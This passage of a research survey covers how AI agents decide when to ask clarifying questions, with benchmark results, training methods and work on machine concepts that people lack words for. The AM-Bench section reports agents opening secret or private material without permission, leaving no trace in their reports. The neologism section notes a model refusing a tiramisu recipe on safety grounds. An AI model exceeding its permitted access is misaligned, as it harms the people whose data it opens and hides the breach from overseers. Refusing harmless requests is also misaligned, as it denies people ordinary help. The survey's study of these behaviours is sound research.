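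Deng and colleagues tried the trained questioner with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 clarifying turns and 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 times per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. At least one agent had little room for a larger gain, because it succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the questioner, and 18% when the researchers told it everything at the start. Success peaked at a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell with more. The training needs tasks with their true goals written down, which ordinary users don't supply.

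### Offering choices

An assistant can also show the person a few complete plans and ask which they prefer. The plans can serve both as a recommendation, since the person may take one, and as a question, since the choice reveals something about the person. These two uses might conflict, because the plans most worth recommending could be too alike for the choice to reveal much.

In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, under quite general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about, for any fixed number of options.

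Suppose an assistant has to book a hotel for someone who is equally likely to care about price, quiet or location. The table gives each hotel's score in each case.

| Hotel | Cares about price | Cares about quiet | Cares about location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Central | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All-round | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The assistant asks whether the person would prefer the cheap hotel or the quiet one. If they say "quiet", it books the quiet hotel, which scores 10. If they say "cheap", they could care about either price or location, so it books the all-round hotel, which scores 6, instead of the cheap one, which averages 5.5. This approach averages 7.3 over all three cases, compared with 7 for booking whichever hotel the person picked.

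If the assistant replaces each option with the hotel it would book after that answer, people choose between the all-round hotel and the quiet one, and the average is again 7.3. No other pair has a higher average, either as a recommendation or as a question.

The proof generalises this replacement. Let R(S) be the expected score if the person gets whichever option they pick from the set S, and let Q(S) be the expected score if the assistant hears the pick and then chooses the best option from the whole catalogue. Q(S) is at least R(S), because the assistant can always give the person what they picked. Now let S be the best set to ask about, and let T be the set of options the assistant would choose after each possible answer. If the person picks from T directly, they do at least as well as when the assistant assigns them an option from T, so R(T) is at least Q(S). The best set to recommend,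 S*, does at least as well as T, which gives

Q(S*) ≥ R(S*) ≥ R(T) ≥ Q(S)

No set beats S as a question, so all four must be equal and S* is a best question too.

The result compares sets of the same size and assumes the assistant will act right after the answer, so a longer series of questions could do better. It also assumes that people pick the option that is best for them. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), Viappiani and Boutilier report that the result still holds if people make mistakes at a constant rate, with a small change to allow for smaller sets. If people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question.

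The proof also assumes that people have settled preferences. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), Viappiani and Boutilier call this assumption a methodological convenience and acknowledge that people often construct their preferences as they decide.

The theorem also saves a lot of computing time. With 506 products to choose from, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while finding the best recommendation set took two days. Starting from any set and repeating the replacement step until nothing changed took 0.05 seconds, but this can stop at a set that isn't the best.

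For the shared folder, the options would be complete lists of files to delete. The person would see the contract template in these lists, but might never have thought of it if asked what "old" means.

### Which side effects to ask about

Even when the goal is clear, the assistant may not know what it is allowed to disturb along the way. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers a robot that has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The robot changes nothing without explicit permission, but asking about every object in the house would be too burdensome for the user.

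Zhang and colleagues' robot asks only about side effects that some best plan would cause. It first plans as if it had permission for everything. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans as if the carpet were off limits, and the new plan moves a box and opens a door, so those are relevant too. It keeps planning with different combinations of these ruled out until no new side effects turn up. A third box and another door appear in no plan, so the robot never asks about them. The method finds every relevant side effect without trying every combination, and in this example it skips 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant objects.

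Whether one answer matters can also depend on another. Moving either box is useful only if the robot may open the door, so it should ask about the door first. If the robot can interrupt only once, it asks about a fixed number of side effects, choosing the set that limits how much worse off it could be than if it had asked about a different one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers look for the fewest questions needed to find a permitted plan or prove that none exists.

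An assistant clearing out a folder could work the same way. If its quickest plan would break links in other people's documents, it should ask about the links, but it shouldn't mention the calendar if no sensible plan would change it. But the robot starts with a complete model of the house, including a list of everything its actions could change. An assistant that doesn't know a billing program reads the price spreadsheet can't predict that removing the spreadsheet would affect billing, so it will never ask about it.

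### Facts that only sound important

Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues described earlier, tests whether language models can tell which facts would change a plan. It scores each plan by its loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. The minimax regret of not knowing a fact is then

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true}

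If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, Δ is 0.

A fact can matter a lot to the person and still have zero regret. In one task, the assistant chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so learning the price in advance wouldn't recover any of the lost profit. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

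The benchmark includes similar-sounding facts to test whether models detect this difference. Tang and colleagues call these facts "twins" because each has the same form as a relevant fact. A model that asks about everything will therefore uncover twins and relevant facts equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
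|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The earlier ranges leave out GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked hardly any questions. When the models had to ask for the facts, between 58% and 98% of their first plans couldn't be carried out, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. So failing to find out the facts caused most of the loss, and poor planning caused much less.

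On 17 larger tasks, the preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on the smaller tasks, and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

The benchmark is harder than real life in one way, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "Any other constraints?" gets no information. Tang and colleagues need this rule because otherwise the operator could reveal every fact at once. A real dispatcher asked whether anything was different today would probably mention a van that had to be back early, but might leave out a rule too familiar to seem worth mentioning.

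The models could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which brought the average loss down to between 0.42 and 0.62. The improvement would have looked larger with an ordinary simulated operator, which, as noted earlier, supplies the correcting fact far more often than people do. Tang and colleagues therefore tuned their simulated operator to human replies, and it left the fact out of 48% of its replies to wrong plans, close to the human rate. They still judge asking by the first plan, because a model can learn from a rejection that something is wrong even if it never asked a question. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 by revising rejected plans.

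Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver that scores plans could also rank questions. An assistant that plans van routes already has a solver and could do this, but no solver exists for most office work.

### Questions the person can answer

In Ask2Decide, the operators have the answers written down. Outside a benchmark, an assistant may ask the right question and find that the person doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem using software bug reports. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out some information, and counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the rewritten one didn't.

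Comparing questions from two models, they found four ways in which answerable questions tended to differ from unanswerable ones, though the differences were small:

| Answerable questions ask for | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the person can share | The error output | The order in which internal components run |
| A precise value | Which version of Python they use | Which version would be best |
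| Something small | A ten-line script that shows the fault | A description of the whole system |
| Something the person can do | Run the tests and paste the result | Predict what a redesign would change |

They then trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before a separate agent tries to fix the fault. Training rewarded questions that were specific to the report, not already answered in it, answerable by the person, and aimed at the kinds of information most closely associated with a successful fix. The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports, with a simulated user answering from the originals.

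| Who asked | Questions per report | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the reward for useful kinds of information | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the original report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three faults out of 250, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% asked for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable and the answers to all of GPT-5 nano's were already in the report.

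Removing the answerability reward eliminated nearly all of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. Their figures suggest this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without that reward, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of faults with the same share. The training probably changed the questions in some other way too.

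The test for answerability is also rough. A real user might be able to answer a question that the original report doesn't, by running a command or asking a colleague. They might also be unable to answer a question about an error message because they have closed the window it appeared in.

The owner of the shared folder doesn't know which programs read the price spreadsheet. But if the assistant asks where the prices on the company's bills come from, the owner may at least know who to ask.

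## Whether language models ask when they should

An assistant may be able to come up with a good question and still not ask it. Ordinary training does little to encourage language models to ask, and researchers have tried several ways to change that.

### Why a question loses to an answer

In RLHF, the training on people's ratings described earlier, a rater typically reads a request and two replies, then picks the better one. Suppose someone who is working on two reports asks for a summary of "the report". One reply summarises the annual report, and the other asks which report they mean. Only the first looks like finished work to the rater. Raters also mostly judge requests that other people wrote, so they can't tell whether the summary covers the wrong report. If enough raters choose the summary, the model learns to guess, even if half of the people who send that request get a summary of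 the wrong report.

Automatic scoring has the same effect. Coding models practise on problems that come with tests, and Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that such tests encourage guessing. They removed part of the instructions for standard programming problems, or made it vague, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write the code. Its code passed the tests 9% of the time, compared with 89% when it had the missing information. But when nobody can answer questions, a model that asks one instead of writing code passes no tests, so a model rewarded for passing tests still does better to guess.

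In *Assistance with Large Language Models* (2022), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3 on example conversations to answer clear questions directly and ask about vague ones. It gave more accurate answers than a version that couldn't ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people at the same points in conversations. The models did less to check that both sides understood each other, and training on preference comparisons made them check even less. The models in both studies are now obsolete, so the studies are useful mainly for their explanations.

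Copying example conversations has a weakness that the CoDraw experiments also showed: a transcript doesn't record whether a question was worth asking. Later methods therefore score a question by what happens after it. (Laboratories also write rules on when their models should ask, which a later section covers.)

### Crediting a question for the replies it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, still compare two replies but look further ahead before choosing one. If a reply is a question, simulated people who interpret the request differently each answer it, and the model then responds to each of them. The question's score depends on how well each response suits the person it answers.

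If six people in ten want the annual report summarised and four want the quarterly one, summarising the annual report satisfies six. Asking first can satisfy all ten, so it scores higher. But the score depends on the list of possible readings. If the list includes far-fetched readings and gives them as much weight as the obvious ones, the model learns to ask about things that nobody means. And unless the designer adds a penalty for asking, a question scores higher even when it improves accuracy only slightly.

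CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a model for how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. To estimate that effect, the model continues the conversation with a simulated person several times from each candidate reply. The reward combines the quality of the finished work, a penalty for length, and another language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. In a study with 201 people, which is stronger evidence than tests with simulated people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. However, a model can earn a good interactivity rating by asking questions that make it seem engaged but don't change the result.

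### Setting a price on questions

The best response to an ambiguous request also depends on the circumstances. Someone driving can answer a short question but can't take in a long list of possibilities, while someone at a desk may prefer to skim the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between guessing, answering several readings at once, and asking, according to prices that it receives with each request. Its reward is

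accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. Suppose a question and a ten-word list would each raise accuracy by 15 points, with a penalty of α points for the question and β points for each word in the list. If β is 0.7, the list's penalty is 7 points, for a net gain of 8. If α is 2, asking has a net gain of 13, so the model should ask. If α is 20, asking has a net loss of 5, so the model should give the list. If α is 20 and β is 5, the list's penalty is 50 points, so the model should guess.

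In this training, which the researchers call self-play, one copy of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, plays the person, and another plays the assistant. Each round has four steps:

1. The two copies hold many conversations about each query, with prices drawn at random.
2. For each pair of prices, a program finds the course of action, such as asking and then answering, that earned the highest average reward across the possible readings.
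3. It selects the best conversations that followed that course.
4. The assistant trains on those conversations and starts the next round.

The average in the second step matters because a guess can earn a high reward by luck in a single conversation.

The model's instructions stated a penalty for each clarifying question. Before training, on a set of factual queries, the model asked clarifying questions about 67% of the ambiguous queries and 65% of the clear ones, and it asked more often when the penalty was higher. After three rounds of training, those rates fell to 40% and 26%, and the model asked less often as the penalty rose, even at penalties not used in training. Accuracy rose from 16 to 20 on ambiguous queries and from 33 to 41 on clear ones.

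Asking questions on about a quarter of clear queries is less wasteful than it looks, because questions carried no penalty in about a third of the conversations. Even the best choices in hindsight would have included questions on 20% of the clear queries. The reward also applies the same penalty to a question that takes a second to answer as to one that takes an hour. Berant and colleagues allowed only one question per conversation, but if more were allowed, a fixed penalty per question would favour packing several questions into one. They also leave open how to determine the penalties for a real person.

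### Comparing asking with carrying on

An agent that does well after asking a question might have done equally well without asking. To measure the question's effect, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it continues as it normally would. The question's value is the average result of the first group minus that of the second. Agents in the second group may still ask something later, so the difference measures only what the question adds to the agent's usual behaviour.

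Suppose an agent books the right flight six times out of ten without asking anything, and nine times out of ten after asking when the person has to arrive. The question's value is the difference, 0.3. If the agent then learns to find the deadline in the person's calendar and succeeds nine times out of ten unaided, the question's value falls to zero. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring the values of questions as the agent improves. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict these values. It chooses which questions to try during training, and later asks the one with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

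Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small model. One benchmark, IN3, mixes complete and incomplete instructions and tests whether the agent asks about the incomplete ones and proceeds with the complete ones. The untrained model decided correctly 65.7% of the time, the best alternative method 77.5%, and CLEAT 84.0%. CLEAT was better at deciding whether to ask than at getting all the information it needed. It recovered 68% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance. On another set of incomplete requests, it resolved every missing point in 35% of tasks, although it gave the right answer in 48%.

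The researchers also chose which questions to try in training by estimated information gain instead of predicted value. Compared with no guidance, this helped in four settings but lowered success by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 on telecoms tasks. They suggest informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

CLEAT's signal can mislead too. If an agent ignores the answers it gets, asking doesn't improve its results, so the training teaches it not to ask when it should be learning to use the answers. The controller also asks whenever it predicts a gain above zero, so it accounts for the person's time only if the benchmark's score already includes a penalty for using it. The method needs many runs from the same moment with the same goal, which are possible only with a simulated person, and its questions come from a fixed menu.

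### What a late answer is worth

All these methods reward questions, but an answer may come too late to use. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value, using 84 incomplete instructions. Each was missing the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint, or context.

The researchers first ran each agent on the complete instruction to find out how many actions it usually took. They then gave it the incomplete version, removed its ability to ask questions, and supplied the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. In other runs, the agent never received the information. The message was worded like an afterthought from the user, such as a note that the file should be in one format and not another. The results therefore show how much an answer helped at each point, whether or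 not the agent would have asked for it.

The experiment covered more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use outside tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs that can take over a hundred actions.

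| Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
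| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% only a quarter of the benefit remained. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues explain that nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, whereas an input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by searching its environment. They conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The SWE-Bench Pro results support this, but on MCP-Atlas most of the benefit of that information was gone by 30%. Constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas even when the agent knew them from the start, so only SWE-Bench Pro shows how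 their value declines.

According to the paper's abstract, answers after the midpoint are worse than none. That matches the results for answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success fell to 0.25 when the answer came 90% of the way through, compared with 0.33 with no answer. But on SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints were better than no answer. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, which may be why an early reminder sometimes beat the complete instruction. The samples for answers about context were even smaller and showed no clear pattern.

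A third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. Its tasks were so hard that agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with complete instructions, and the timing of clarification made little difference.

Late answers also waste work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received the information at 10% had taken an average of 0.7 actions that an agent with the complete instruction wouldn't have taken, compared with 10.4 for agents that received it at 90%. So an assistant should find out what the clear-out is for before it starts on the folder, even if it leaves questions about particular files until later.

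### How often models ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions per model on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%, which would be late for a question about the goal.

The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. It asked questions in half the sessions, which isn't obviously too much, because every instruction was missing something, though some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, but the two models differ in many ways besides the questions they ask, so those questions may not explain the difference in success.

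These models are now about a year old. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from the one behind CLEAT, tested five newer ones. It also varied the harness, the software around a model that assembles its input and carries out its actions. Each of the 48 tasks had seven versions, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Every model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

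With complete instructions, agents finished the task and kept to its constraints in 76.5% of runs. The table shows the results for incomplete instructions.

| Problem with the instruction | Asked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
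| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. That makes sense, because an agent can choose an interpretation of an ambiguous goal but can't easily continue without any goal. The agents hardly ever asked about constraints, because they could finish the work without knowing them.

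The 0% for missing constraints partly reflects the test's design, which scores agents on rules that nobody told them. But some of those rules forbade opening secret or private material, and a careful worker might ask before doing that. If an agent opens such material without asking, the person who gave the instructions may never find out. In one task with an ambiguous constraint, some agents opened secret material while writing a report on website traffic, and their reports were byte-for-byte identical to those of agents that hadn't.

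The harness changed how often the same model asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw but 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10%) than in OpenClaw (19%). A model's asking rate therefore means little without the name of the harness. When NullClaw was excluded, though, asking rates varied more between models than between harnesses.

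Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues counted each run in which the agent asked a question as succeeding at the average rate for the same model and harness on the complete instruction. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with a missing constraint it rose only from 0% to 3.2%. The few agents that asked when a constraint was missing would have succeeded 65% of the time with full information, so agents failed there mostly because they didn't ask.

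More deliberation doesn't seem to cure this by itself, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort in the REVOIR tests.

### What they ask about

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models as agents on 74 web browser tasks, such as finding information, booking a stay or sending an email. A language model played 44 users of different ages, backgrounds and expertise. It reworded each task as four of these users might, sometimes leaving out or adding requirements, and answered the agents' questions. The agents met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones.

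The table shows how often each model asked at least one question about a reworded request.

| Model | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |
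| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The models asked clarifying questions least often in information tasks, where the simulated people left out the most. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of these tasks. In 46% of the information tasks that scored worse after rewording, the models missed a requirement that the person hadn't mentioned, compared with under 2% of the action tasks.

The questions the models did ask were often not about missing information. Of 609 questions from all nine models, 24% concerned a requirement the person had omitted, 53% concerned one already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement. Some of the 53% were surely reasonable, since a request for confirmation necessarily repeats something already said. On action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the cases where the person wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% of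 the cases where the person simply told them to act.

Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. They met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. Better questions would have fixed only part of the loss from rewording. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent tried to do something the person had asked for and got it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely on requirements the person never mentioned.

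ClarEval tells agents to ask questions, so it tests whether they ask about the right things rather than whether they choose to ask. It gives eleven coding agents problems with a missing goal, a missing technical detail or a vague term. A fixed script answers their questions. For example, an agent that asks about sorting order is told to sort from highest to lowest. In its first reply, each agent raised between 77% and 87% of the main points that needed settling. Models that rarely ask questions may therefore still be able to ask sensible ones when told to.

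The agents differed much more over a whole conversation. GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing technical details, while CodeLlama-70B obtained 39%. GPT5-Coder also needed fewer turns, obtaining a detail by turn 1.5 on average, compared with turn 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Li, Wu and Chang found that GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder would ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sorting order. The surrounding software also seems to matter, since GPT-5 obtained 75% of the details in one coding tool, Codex, and 40% in another, Aider.

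These are small, self-contained programming problems with gaps that the researchers created. In Ask2Decide, where facts sound similar, newer models had much more trouble telling which ones mattered.

### When forcing a question does harm

Developers could require models that ask too seldom to ask questions, but this brought no clear improvement when Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The model asked 2.4 questions per task on average and took 9.5 more steps, but the share of requirements it met on reworded requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

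On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, success fell from 58% to 47%. Five of the 36 tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In all five, the simulated person's answer added a condition that wasn't in the task, such as a message to confirm before hiring someone. The agent obeyed and never submitted anything. In the main experiment, agents sometimes asked which year the person meant. In one typical task, all four simulated people said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent that received the original instruction passed without asking.

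This is weak evidence against asking real people, because 78% of the simulated people's answers in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. A real person may also form a new wish when asked, as the folder's owner might about the project that could restart. That person would want the assistant to act on the new wish, but the test would count this as a failure because it scores the result against the original instruction.

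AM-Bench probably errs in the other direction. Its estimates assume that one question recovers all the information missing from the instruction, but people in the Ask2Decide experiments often gave incomplete answers.

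## Distinctions for which people have no words

The operators in the Ask2Decide experiments could at least understand a question about when a van had to be back. Sometimes, though, there is a concept gap, meaning that the assistant's model includes a distinction for which the person has no concept or words. If the assistant's uncertainty is about that distinction, there may be no way to phrase a question that the person would understand.

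### Two plans that fit every description

Suppose the owner of the shared folder asks the assistant to "arrange the archive so that it makes sense." The assistant has learned from the records of thousands of offices, and its model computes a number, z, from which files are near each other. No English word means z. The nearest phrase is probably "hangs together", but people use it for archives with high z and low z alike. In the records, half the people who gave this instruction later undid arrangements with high z, the other half undid arrangements with low z, and none of them could say what was wrong.

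The assistant now has two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Files kept | 600 | 600 |
| Folders | 12 | 12 |
| Main order | By project | By project |
| File names | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| z | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Whatever the owner would say about plan A is also true of plan B. (Strictly, they could read both lists of 600 locations and find differences. But z depends on all the locations at once, and no remark about a particular file reveals whether it is high or low.) Let θ_A be the intent of someone who wants low z, and θ_B the intent of someone who wants high z. For any question q that the owner understands, and any answer y,

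P(y | q, θ_A) = P(y | q, θ_B)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the two intents by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the assistant's belief doesn't change. If the right plan scores 10 and the wrong one 0, acting now scores 5 on average. A perfect answer would be worth another 5, but every question the assistant can ask is worth 0. The assistant could get around this with words only by asking an indirect question, if the two groups happened to differ in something they could report, such as their profession.

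The price spreadsheet was an easier problem because its owner would have understood the danger as soon as somebody pointed it out. Open texture is a different problem, because the person sees the odd case clearly but has no rule for it.

People can want things they have no concept of, including tastes. Cooks made broths rich in a certain savoury taste for centuries before the chemist Kikunae Ikeda named it "umami" in 1908. A diner could have preferred one bowl to another every time without being able to ask for the taste that made the difference.

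### Gavagai

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a translator in a similar position. The translator meets a man whose language nobody else has studied. A rabbit runs past and he says, "Gavagai." She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", so she points at other animals and asks, "Gavagai?" He says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.

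A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". He asks the same questions and gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. "A brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would also fit those answers. Asking about more rabbits won't help, because a yes is consistent with all of these translations.

An assistant that asks "Do you want the archive to hang together?" will get a yes that fits both plans equally well. Quine's translator has a similar problem, but Quine thought there was no fact to discover about which translation is right, because nothing about meaning goes beyond how people behave. In the assistant's case, z does have a true value, either 0.2 or 0.9, and the owner will keep one arrangement and undo the other. Engineers may also be able to read z directly from the model, whereas the translator had only assent and dissent to go on.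 The assistant's problem could therefore have a solution, if the assistant can find something better than a yes-or-no question in existing words.

### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who researches how people can understand AI systems, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she placed the 37th move of a 2016 Go game in the machine-only part. The move, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, baffled the commentators and changed the course of the game. Kim wants a language that makes the circles overlap more. She expects it to look unlike any human language and differ from task to task.

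A baffling move by a chess program is weak evidence that the program is using a concept unfamiliar to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note that superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. The move alone doesn't show which one produced it.

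Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from Kim's picture and argue for coining words. They concede that a long enough description in ordinary English might capture any machine concept. But without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they meant it, and they couldn't go on to make "houseboat". New words also help people avoid assuming that a network's concept is the same as the human one. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages the assumption, while a new word would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has mapped.

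Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tried three words on Gemma, a small Google model:

- One replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words." Gemma had met none of the length limits in the test, and with the new word it met many of them.
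- Another asked for variety. Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7 and had succeeded only about 20% of the time after a hundred tries. The new word raised its success rate sharply.
- The last stood for Gemma's own idea of a good reply. Gemma wrote several replies to each instruction and scored them, and the word learned the contrast between its favourites and its least favourites. Asked for an "extremely good" reply in this sense, it wrote effusively and gave itself 3.8 out of 5 on average. "Extremely not good" replies averaged 3.2, and one of them refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds.

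To ask a question, an assistant needs words like the last one, which convey a concept from the machine to the person. People already had words for length and variety. But to understand the new word, the researchers had to read the replies and notice that they were effusive.

### When a model explains its own word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a later version of Gemma new words and asked it what they meant. When they asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack".

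"Give me a lack answer" is barely English to a person, but it cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms.

One way to test an explanation is to replace the new word with it and measure whether the model behaves the same way. In a test across seven concepts, the new words reproduced 92% of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, reproduced 83%, and the best single synonym for each word reproduced 39%.

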